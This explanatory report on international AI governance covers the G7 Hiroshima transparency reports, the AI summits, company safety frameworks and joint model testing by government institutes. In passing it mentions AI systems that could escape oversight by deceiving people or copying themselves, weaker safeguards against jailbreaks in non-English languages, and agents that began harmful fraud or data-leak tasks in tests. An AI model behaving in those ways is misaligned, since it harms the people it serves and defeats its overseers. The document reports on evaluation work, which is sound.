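Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) refers readers to the Transparency Hub, a section of the company's website, for all or part of the information in 36 of its 39 answers. The report itself contains a few facts. For example, it says that new employees learn about the Responsible Scaling Policy, under which Anthropic adds safeguards as its models become more capable. It also says that the company has signed an agreement to share information about threats with other members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

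A reader who follows the links can learn much more, including the test results in the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the detailed document published with that model. Linking also lets the company describe a practice once and reuse the text, because the Anthropic Hub labels its policies with the commitments they serve, including the Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments. But Anthropic can rewrite the Hub at any time, so someone who opens the report later may find the policies of that day rather than those of April 2025.

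According to OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the company worked with more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, before launching GPT-4o. It had also worked with the American and British government institutes and two independent laboratories, METR and Apollo. OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before it deploys models that reach "High" capability and before it further develops models that reach "Critical" capability.

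The report gives less detail about results. OpenAI lists measures it uses, such as how often its systems flag a model's outputs, but gives no values for them. OpenAI provides only general information about training data in its system cards, citing trade secrets. It also says that government institutes tested its models, but the report does not include their findings.

Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is the most informative of the three about who does the testing. A central red team, independent of the product groups, tests models and products that the company considers high-risk. The teams that build the other models and products generally do their own testing. Microsoft tracks three dangerous capabilities: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations, and advanced autonomy. It promises to pause development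 and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce.

Microsoft also concedes that many widely used benchmarks translate poorly to real-world settings and that scientifically valid ways of evaluating generative AI are still at an early stage. However, its account of testing does not identify any release that the process delayed or stopped, so an outsider cannot tell how strictly the company applies its own rules. The OECD evidently published the report without editing it, since one of the opening paragraphs appears twice in a row.

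### What the OECD found

In September 2025 the OECD published *How are AI developers managing risks?*, an analysis of the first 20 reports. Its findings on risk assessment, summarised in the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, are broadly encouraging. Organisations combined numerical measures with expert judgement, and many used red-teaming and AI-assisted tools. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Larger technology firms tended to look at risks to society as a whole and had more advanced evaluation methods, while other organisations assessed the risks of particular applications. Watermarking and similar tools were still uncommon, and mostly larger firms were trying them out.

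In *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, a comment for the regulatory news service MLex, Hersey (2025) noted how much the organisations emphasised European Union legislation as an influence on their AI governance. If the legislation did influence them, some of the good practice that companies reported under the voluntary code may result more from binding EU law than from the code.

All of these findings rest on what the organisations chose to write, and organisations that volunteer are probably more careful than average. Several participants said that filling in the form had improved communication between their technical, legal and executive teams and clarified who was responsible for what. This result is easier to believe than the others because it does not depend on outsiders trusting the answers.

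### The main criticisms and the replies

Bogen and colleagues did the most thorough outside review. They read 24 reports, surveyed 110 people and interviewed developers, civil society groups and people who had helped design the framework. Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, which published the review, and one author had moved to Amazon Web Services by the time it came out. The review is still fairly critical of the companies.

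One complaint is that the reports are vague self-descriptions. Most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do, and they rarely gave figures such as error rates. Some large developers relied heavily on links to their own documents, although they had the staff to write detailed answers. Bogen and colleagues partly blame the questions, many of which asked whether an organisation did something but not how. The form was also meant to document practices, not to judge how well they worked. The new questions about who approves a deployment, and on what evidence, should help, but version 2.0 does not require developers to include test results in their reports.

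Nobody verifies the answers either. The OECD essentially says so in a disclaimer, and it makes each organisation responsible for its own accuracy. Its summary of the first round describes the reports as good-faith contributions towards openness. The OECD is candid about this, but a customer or a foreign government still has little reason to rely on a report. Bogen and colleagues propose a modest improvement, which is that companies disclose which parts of a report independent auditors reviewed, when they did so and what they found. The new question about government institutes is a small step in that direction, because an institute could confirm or deny that it took part.

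The reports are also hard to compare. In the first round, 13 organisations described practices across the whole company, 10 mixed these with details of specific models, and one concentrated on models. The usual defence is that a looser form lets very different organisations take part. Participants also strongly opposed any ranking of the reports, which they thought would punish honesty and deter others. That concern is reasonable, because a scoring system might well have marked Microsoft down for admitting the weaknesses of its tests. But Bogen and colleagues observe that comparison could also expose gaps in companies' practices, which gives companies a less admirable reason to resist it.

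The companies that report have also influenced the form. The industry group Business at OECD (2025) noted that leading AI developers had informed the OECD's work on the first version, and Microsoft belonged to the informal task force that developed the second. This probably made the questions more practical and may have kept out some awkward ones. IT Brief Australia reported that Microsoft considers consistent measurement a major gap in the sector. Tick-boxes standardise the answers, but two companies can still measure the same risk differently.

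### The Friends Group

The Friends Group of governments backing the Hiroshima process began in May 2024. It had 69 member countries plus the European Union by August 2026, according to the Japanese news report *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026). A parallel Partners' Community, for companies, international organisations and civil society groups, had 52 members by October. CAIDP reports that the Friends Group adopted its Action Plan 2026 at the end of a meeting in Tokyo on 15–16 March 2026. The G7's digital ministers welcomed the plan in May.

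The size of the group is better evidence of diplomatic support than of reporting. In January 2026 Bogen and colleagues counted 13 member countries whose organisations could not use the framework because their governments did not meet the OECD's conditions. The 13 included Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, as well as three EU members whose organisations might qualify through the EU. The 31 reports of October 2026 came from only nine countries.

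### No American order sends companies to the framework

The United States endorses the framework abroad. The G7 digital ministers, including the American representative, commended the revised version in their May 2026 declaration and called it "a key multi-stakeholder platform" for making approaches to AI risk more coherent. The chair's statement from their October meeting also mentioned it among the existing work the G7 could draw on.

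As of early December 2026, no US executive order appears to have referred companies to the framework. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore report by choice, and Meta and xAI are not disobeying any presidential instruction by not taking part.

American policy has influenced the questionnaire more than the reverse. The form lists NIST's AI Risk Management Framework among the standards a company can say it follows. A developer whose models CAISI has tested can mention this in its report, but gains no legal advantage in Washington by doing so. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments could reward good reports when choosing suppliers. A president could probably arrange this for federal purchasing by executive order, because the order would direct the agencies that buy AI and leave developers free not to report.

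## What the AI summits agreed and what the United States signed

The United States signed the main declarations of the AI summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul and New Delhi, but refused to sign the one in Paris. In 2023 and 2024 the Biden administration signed texts about catastrophic harm and government testing. In February 2026 the Trump administration signed a much vaguer text about spreading AI's benefits, a day after the head of its delegation told the summit that the United States rejected global governance of AI altogether.

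| Summit | Main government text | Who backed it | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU, including China | Signed |
| Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul Declaration, by leaders | 10 countries and the EU, without China | Signed |
| Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Signed |
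| Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | More than 50 countries, including China and India | Refused |
| New Delhi, 16–21 February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact | 89 countries and the EU, including China | Signed |

### Bletchley Park: catastrophic risk and government testing

The British government brought about 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society to Bletchley Park. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) dealt mainly with "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced of the day. The signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either deliberate or accidental. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and admitted that nobody fully understood what the models could do.

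The signatories' commitments were weaker than their warnings. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop national policies in response, but accepted that those policies might differ with each country's circumstances and laws. This flexibility probably made it easier for the United States and China to sign the same document.

On the second day, a smaller group discussed testing. It consisted of the G7 countries, Australia, Singapore, South Korea, the EU and ten AI companies or divisions, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI. China was not part of it. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the governments recognised that they had a growing role in making sure outside evaluators examined frontier models before and after release. They also planned to share the results, where safe, with other countries where a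 model would be available.

The statement gives no government the right to see a model or the power to delay its release, although the British hosts described it as an agreement on state-led testing before release. It also makes each government responsible for models developed in its own country. Most of the companies present were American, so the plan depended heavily on what the US government was willing to do.

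Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said in *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023* that the new US AI Safety Institute would carry out priorities of Biden's executive order, and she promised a formal partnership with its British counterpart. Vice President Kamala Harris argued for a broader idea of safety in a London speech, *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023). She said that AI-made bioweapons demanded global action, but so did a faulty algorithm that removes an elderly patient from a health plan.

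Some participants wanted to go much further. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records proposals to give voluntary promises a legal basis, to test models while developers are still training them, and to presume a model dangerous until its developer proves it safe. The participants left these ideas for later summits. They also expected the Hiroshima code, published three days earlier, to become a baseline for leading developers.

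### Seoul: thresholds and a promise to stop

South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the second summit. At the leaders' session, the ten countries and the EU that had discussed testing at Bletchley Park signed the Seoul Declaration. Ministers from a larger group issued a separate statement the next day. Chinese officials, academics and companies attended in person, according to the UK government (2024), but China signed neither text.

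The United States signed both, and also a Statement of Intent on safety science annexed to the leaders' declaration. The Australian government collected the three texts in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Officials had more to do under these texts than under the Bletchley Declaration. Leaders promised to support the practical use of the Hiroshima code. In the Statement of Intent, they proposed that their safety institutes share information about models, create evaluations together and make their methods compatible. They also wanted a network of institutes, which their governments founded that November as the International Network.

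The ministers went into more detail about severe risks. They named models that could help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and models that could escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals before the Paris summit.

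Sixteen companies made a separate set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined them in February 2025, according to MLex (2025). Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a company has to publish a safety framework in which it does the following:

1. It explains how it will assess the risks of a model, before release and, where appropriate, before and during training.
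2. It sets thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced.
3. It describes the safeguards that will keep risks below those thresholds.
4. It sets out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold.

Under the Seoul text, a company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if its safeguards cannot keep the risks below the thresholds. The White House commitments of July 2023 contained no similar promise, but the Seoul text otherwise draws heavily on them. One paragraph lists eight current best practices, from red-teaming to AI for the world's greatest challenges, which match the eight subjects of the White House commitments in the same order.

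Each company chooses its own thresholds, which weakens the promise to stop. Companies should take advice from trusted outsiders, including their home governments where appropriate, and should make it possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. They may change their approach if they explain the change publicly.

### Have the companies kept their Seoul promises?

The companies had until the Paris summit to publish their frameworks. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, 12 of the 20 signatories had published them, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, names six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. The other two were IBM, which had summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung.

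Publishing a framework is the easiest part of the agreement to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria to find out what they commit companies to. The researchers, who work at the research organisation SaferAI, drew the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the company's decisions. A framework scored zero for any practice it did not mention, and less for a vague promise than for a firm one. Two researchers did the first scoring and two others reviewed it.

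Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best provision on each criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores cannot all be due to an impossible standard.

The weakest areas include some that the Seoul commitments specifically cover. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition, although the Seoul text says it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. Most frameworks also used noncommittal phrases such as "may consider" for big decisions, including whether to pause development.

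The criteria behind these scores are much stricter than the Seoul text, so a score of 18% does not mean that a company kept 18% of its promises. The scores also measure documents rather than conduct. xAI's framework promised to share evaluation results, but the company released Grok 4 without a model card, where such results usually appear. Another company might have good practices that it never wrote down. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

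A later and broader assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers nine companies, seven of them Seoul signatories. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI. It gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026, partly through a survey of the companies, and seven outside experts graded the results. The index rated the frameworks of Anthropic and Meta as substantially implemented, and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as in progress. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no frameworks.

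| Company | Stelling and colleagues' score, 2025 | Future of Life Institute's grade for safety frameworks, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| G42 | 24% | Not graded |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| Amazon | 18% | Not graded |
| Microsoft | 18% | Not graded |
| Nvidia | 16% | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | D |
| Magic | 11% | Not graded |
| Naver | 10% | Not graded |
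| Cohere | 8% | Not graded |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | No framework | D- |
| Mistral | No framework | F |

The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a red line, and that some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped together under terms that everyone could verify.

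The companies have a serious argument that if one careful developer stops alone, less careful ones may overtake it. But the Seoul pledge had no exception for competition. The text lets companies revise their approach, so a revision that a company explains in public may not breach the commitments as written. It still leaves governments with a much weaker assurance than they had in May 2024.

### Paris: two refusals for different reasons

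France called its meeting the AI Action Summit. President Emmanuel Macron wanted to emphasise innovation, investment, sustainability and wide access to AI, according to the University of Arizona. The final statement concerned "inclusive and sustainable" AI for people and the planet. *AI Action Summit* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) reported that India, China, the European Commission and more than 50 other countries signed it, and that discussion of AI's risks was secondary. The American and British governments did not sign.

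Vice President JD Vance led the American delegation less than three weeks after Trump signed Executive Order 14179, his first new order on AI policy. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," Vance told the summit, saying he would talk about AI opportunity instead. Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists the four administration priorities he presented: keeping American AI the global gold standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias from AI, and making sure that AI benefits workers.

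Vance's main economic argument was that heavy regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", as quoted in VOA's *The U.S. Will Continue To Be the 'Gold Standard' in AI*. He credited America's lead to its open regulatory environment. He also objected to foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies operating abroad, but he welcomed international collaboration on AI. Because he criticized the general direction of foreign AI policy, it is unclear from the speech which changes, if any, would have persuaded the United States to sign.

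The British government refused to sign for different reasons from the Americans, who were resisting outside control of AI. It said it agreed with much of the statement, but that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with harder questions about national security. In the same month it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

The American refusal mattered mainly as a political signal, because the government that had helped write the safety agenda at Bletchley Park and Seoul was now its most prominent opponent. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised Vance's speech for rejecting precautionary, European-style regulation in favour of "permissionless innovation", the principle that people should be free to try new technologies without first asking a regulator.

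### New Delhi: rejecting governance and signing the declaration

India's AI Impact Summit was far larger than the earlier meetings. Hundreds of thousands of people took part, and more than 100 countries sent representatives, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026). Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the American delegation. It included a State Department under secretary and William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Kimmitt works on trade, which suited a delegation that had come largely to promote American technology.

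Kratsios (2026) said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that governance had to be local because it should serve the needs of particular people. He said international bodies would bring bureaucracy and centralised control, and that countries should not join efforts that were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". He singled out the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which had not yet held its first meeting, for maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear".

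Kratsios offered American products and help paying for them as an alternative to global rules. Under the American AI Exports Program, partner countries would buy American chips, data centres and models, keep their data at home and adapt the models to local languages. He announced new AI programmes at American development and export-finance agencies, and a Tech Prosperity Corps of Peace Corps volunteers to help governments use the technology. A National Champions Initiative would fit foreign companies' products into American systems. The administration was still interested in common technical standards if industry led the work, and the new AI Agent Standards Initiative was to develop such standards for AI agents.

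Kratsios called the result "real AI sovereignty". A country that followed his advice would own its infrastructure but rely on American suppliers and on the US government's willingness to let them sell.

The New Delhi Declaration came out on 21 February with American support. Eighty-six countries and two international organisations signed at first, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). A few days later, Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) put the total at 89 countries and the EU, including every G7 member. The declaration's seven pillars include skills, science, economic growth, trustworthy systems and wider access to AI. It calls secure and trustworthy AI "foundational to building trust", but contains only voluntary initiatives and no concrete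 commitments.

The US signature is legally consistent with the speech, because the declaration sets up no authority and imposes no rule. It is harder to reconcile with Kratsios's scorn for symbolic efforts, since a declaration without commitments is largely symbolic. The most likely explanation is that the administration objects to international control but not to a joint statement about growth and adoption, which were its own priorities.

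Fortune (2026) reported that leading developers, including Indian ones, had endorsed the two New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which cover usage statistics and testing in under-represented languages. Both are useful and fairly easy to fulfil, but neither adds to the Seoul promises on severe risk.

On the sidelines, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains that is partly meant to counter China. Its members include Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Israel. The administration was therefore willing to work through a limited group of countries when it could lead the group and choose its purpose.

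### The International AI Safety Report

The Bletchley summit also started a scientific project that has outlasted the safety agenda. Every country present, including the United States, welcomed a British plan for a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI. The British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair its writing group. Other academics would help him, and the participating countries would send representatives to an advisory panel. The report was meant to give governments a common account of the evidence without requiring them to agree on policy.

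An interim version of what became the International AI Safety Report was ready for the Seoul summit, where the American delegation and other ministers noted its publication and promised to work on further reports. In the Statement of Intent, American leaders went further and said they intended to use assessments like it to "guide and align" national policies. The full report followed in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, and a second edition in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit.

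The Biden administration therefore helped to launch the report and gave it a place in policy. But the work did not depend on American support, because Britain had commissioned it and independent experts wrote it. The public emphasis changed under Trump. Kratsios did not mention the report in New Delhi, and he criticised policy that concentrated on "speculative risks", the subject on which Bengio's group had been asked to collect evidence.

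### From catastrophic risk to adoption

The summits' focus shifted, as their names show, from safety at Bletchley Park to action in Paris and impact in New Delhi. The shift began before Trump's return, which accelerated it. In 2023, Harris argued for attention to everyday harms, and several participants at Bletchley Park worried that developing countries would feel the effects of AI without having the computing power or data to build it. In Seoul, the leaders made innovation and inclusivity goals equal to safety.

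Kratsios made the American case for the change, arguing that a focus on safety protects established companies from competition and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy. He compared AI with nuclear power, which he thinks the world abandoned for decades out of fear. Poorer countries do lack finance and technical expertise, as he said, and a meeting about the risks of frontier models offers little to a government that cannot afford to run them. The wider agenda also attracted three times as many signatories as the Bletchley Declaration.

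Critics of the change cite the Bletchley Declaration's claim that many of AI's risks are international and need international cooperation. The summits are one of the few places where the American and Chinese governments and the leading developers all meet. If they stop discussing severe risks there, the work falls to the companies or to smaller groups that China does not belong to. The ministers in Seoul had planned to help identify thresholds for severe risk, but less than two years later most of the same governments signed a declaration with no concrete commitments.

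Events in 2026 have strengthened the critics' case. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities and could write working attacks for them without human guidance. In June, about four months after Kratsios spoke of speculative risks, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend a related model, Fable 5, on national security grounds. The administration evidently considered at least one frontier risk concrete enough to act on, though this does not refute its case for wider adoption. Participants at Bletchley Park had observed that governments could address frontier risks and other harms at the same time, and the later summits could have kept both on the agenda.

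### Geneva, June 2027

Switzerland's two priorities for the Geneva summit are innovation with social progress, and reliable and responsible use. The Trump administration could probably sign a declaration based on them, whereas the common global rules that the Swiss president first proposed would have led to a direct dispute with Washington. "Reliable and responsible use" is also broad enough to let another government ask what happened to the thresholds discussed in Seoul.

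## How the Commerce Department works with foreign testing institutes and standards bodies

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments said they intended to make their institutes' testing methods compatible. The Commerce Department does most of this work for the United States. It partners directly with the British institute, belongs to the International Network of government testing bodies, and helps write international technical standards. The institutes have learned much about why one model can score differently in different countries, but none of their agreements requires a government to accept a foreign test in place of its own. The American institute has also expanded its testing at home more visibly than its work with foreign partners.

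### The partnership with Britain

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, signed a memorandum of understanding on AI testing on 1 April 2024. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* presented it as following through on promises made at Bletchley Park. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the two institutes intended to:

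- develop a shared approach to evaluating models, including methods, infrastructure and procedures;
- run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model;
- do technical research together and explore exchanges of staff;
- share information across all their activities, subject to "national laws and regulations, and contracts".

The reference to contracts matters because the institutes depend on companies for access to unreleased models, so what one institute can share with the other may depend on the terms the developer agreed to.

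The American institute signed its first agreements with developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. Each agreement set up a framework for the institute to get access to the company's major new models before and after release. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* said the American institute would work closely with the British institute when suggesting safety improvements to the two companies.

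The institutes then tested two models together before release: the new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, and OpenAI's o1, which came out on 5 December. They planned the o1 tests and interpreted the results together, but each ran its own tests (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The table compares o1 with the best of the older models that each institute tested alongside it.

| Subject | American test | British test |
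|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 40 public challenges: o1 solved 45%, the best older model 35% | 47 challenges, 32 of them private: at "apprentice" level o1 solved 36% or 46%, the best older model 46% |
| Biology | Multiple-choice research questions: o1 was about level with the best older models | Not published |
| Software and AI development | Improving machine-learning models: o1 scored 48%, the best older model 49% | Private software engineering tasks: o1 solved 50%, the best older model 67% |

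The British cybersecurity result for o1 is uncertain because the institutes published two different figures. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* gives 36%, which would put o1 clearly behind an older model, but the summary of cybersecurity findings in the technical report gives 46%, which would put the two level.

The American and British results for o1 do not contradict each other. The Americans found o1 ahead partly because it solved three cryptography challenges that no other model had solved, and the British used different challenges. Testing different things gave the institutes a broader picture of the model, but neither could check the other's scores.

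The institutes warned readers not to treat their results as a sign that o1 was safe or fit for release. The version they received had trouble using software tools, so they adjusted their prompts and helped it recover from errors. It also lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public release. The institutes gave OpenAI their findings as advice before it released the model, and no approval in either country depended on the test.

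In September 2025 the two governments signed a broader technology memorandum that also covered nuclear energy and quantum computing. The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) says the AI clause "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership between the institutes. The institutes would exchange staff and best practices in measurement and standards, and improve their understanding of the most advanced models. The White House description does not mention joint tests, which the 2024 memorandum included.

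The text, published as the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, praises both countries' "pro-innovation legal and regulatory regimes". *U.S./UK Tech Prosperity Deal* (2025), by the law firm Hogan Lovells, says the memorandum gives relatively little detail and does not commit either government to change its laws or policies in specific ways. The United States signed similar technology deals with Japan and South Korea in October 2025.

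### The International Network

The Commerce and State departments hosted the Network's first meeting in San Francisco on 20–21 November 2024. The ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The American institute became the first chair. Most members took part through a specialised AI institute, but some did so through other government bodies, such as the EU's AI Office.

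The members agreed to cooperate on safety research, testing methods, the interpretation of test results, and the inclusion of countries at all stages of development. They started with AI-generated content, tests of general-purpose models, and risk assessment. Governments and charities also promised more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, including problems such as child sexual abuse material and impersonation.

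The US government had both commercial and safety reasons for setting up the Network. The Commerce Department hoped it would lead to "common or compatible safety evaluations and policies". The founding announcement, NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, added that the United States wanted to avoid "a patchwork of global governance that could hamper innovation". American developers would benefit if they could prepare for one kind of test instead of several.

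### How three institutes tested Llama 3.1

Before the San Francisco meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tried out joint testing on Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. Anyone could download the model, so the institutes did not have to negotiate access. Their technical staff met every week during October and November 2024 and recorded each choice they made. They also used two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, to see how well they worked together.

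The institutes chose three public tests:

1. GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems in words;
2. SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, to see whether the model makes up answers;
3. MMMLU, a test of the model's abilities in 14 languages.

All three institutes ran the first two tests, and the American institute ran the third. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* contains the scores.

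| Test | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, first result | 89.9% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| GSM8K, after corrections | 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 77.5% | 73.3% | 82.7% |

The institutes tried to run GSM8K the same way. Each showed the model eight solved problems and asked it to write out its reasoning. The American and Singaporean institutes even used the same eight examples, yet the scores they recorded differed by 6.5 percentage points.

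To find out why Llama scored lower on arithmetic in Singapore's test than in the American one, the three teams exchanged code and read the model's answers together. They had used different rules for extracting the final answer from the model's text and different limits on the length of its reasoning. Once they had dealt with these differences, Singapore's score rose to within 0.2 points of the American one, which showed that the gap had come from how the teams ran the test.

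The disagreement on SQuAD 2.0 was harder to remove because the teams had deliberately used different prompts. The Americans asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions. The British and Singaporeans gave it basic instructions without asking for reasoning, although Singapore included four solved examples. The American score was 9.4 points above the British one. (These are F1 scores, which combine how much of the model's answer was correct with how much of the correct answer it gave.)

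Both methods were valid. The American score is a better guide to what a determined user could get out of Llama, and the British score is probably closer to what a casual user would get. The choice of method could matter a great deal if governments based rules on scores. If both countries had required extra safeguards for any model scoring above 80% on this test, Llama would have needed them in the United States but not in the United Kingdom.

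In the language test, Llama did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the Americans had written their examples of reasoning in English for all 14 languages, which may have exaggerated the gap. The members concluded that native speakers could help write fairer tests. This is one of the better arguments for a network with members like Kenya, since a single institute is unlikely to have staff who speak every language in which people use a model.

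The institutes suggested writing down the method before testing, agreeing in advance on how to report negative results, and publishing a range of scores for different prompts. They admitted that the first two tests were probably too easy to distinguish between good models, but they were mainly interested in the process. Testing an unreleased model on dangerous skills would be harder to coordinate, because the institutes might not be free to exchange code and transcripts as they did here.

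### The later exercises

Singapore led the second exercise, which tested whether safeguards work in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the members translated more than 6,000 prompts and put them to two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Singapore ran all the tests, and Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on slightly different set-ups. Safeguards in other languages tended to be somewhat weaker than in English, with the rate of acceptable answers within about 10–15% of that in English. They were weakest against "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. The testers also found that literal translation was not enough, because details such as an English name left in a Japanese prompt could make the test less effective.

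The third exercise tested AI agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led the part on cyberattacks. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyber tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). In Singapore's part, two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one agent behaved safely in about 46% of cases on average and the other in about 23%.

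In the agents exercise, members used both people and AI models to judge what the agents had done, and the two often disagreed about the same record. Depending on the language, one AI judge differed from the human verdict in 15–36% of cases and the other in 23–41%. When some agents began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, the human judges failed them for starting, but some AI judges passed them because they had not finished. Two institutes could therefore use the same model, tasks and prompts and still publish different results unless they also agreed on what counts as a failure.

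Neither report lists the United States among the participants, so it apparently took no part in the next two rounds of joint testing after helping to lead the pilot. It had not left the Network, since the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources names it among those represented at the July 2025 meeting in Vancouver, where the Network presented the third exercise.

### The new name and the first guidance

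In December 2025, CAISI hosted the Network in San Diego alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. The members dropped "safety" from the Network's name, renaming it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the new name to the group's evolving priorities. The membership stayed the same, and the United Kingdom became Network Coordinator.

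The first result, in February 2026, was a short text on automated evaluations. It has eight areas of consensus and five open questions, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The members agreed, for example, that evaluators should define their purpose first, let others reproduce their results, state how uncertain the results are and consider different languages. They had not settled how much information evaluators should share, or how to test a whole AI system rather than only its model. The areas of agreement are sensible but very general, and few evaluators would dispute that objectives should be clear.

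The British and American institutes described this text differently. The British wrote about building trust and helping people adopt AI with confidence. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI aims through the Network to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". CAISI also promised to keep advocating for US interests. The technical content evidently suited both governments, which may be why they have found measurement easier to discuss than safety.

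The Network completed more detailed guidance in time for its July 2026 meeting in Seoul. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for third-party evaluators, meaning testers independent of the developer. Its advice on comparing results deals with both of the disagreements from the Llama pilot:

- Evaluators should always score answers in the same way, with the same criteria and graders. This would have prevented part of the confusion over GSM8K.
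- They should decide whether to standardise prompts according to their purpose. If they want to know what a model is capable of, they may need to find the prompts that work best for each model, much as the Americans did on SQuAD 2.0.

The second piece of advice means scores from two countries can still differ for good reasons. Evaluators have to document each change they make to the prompts, so a foreign institute can at least see where a difference came from.

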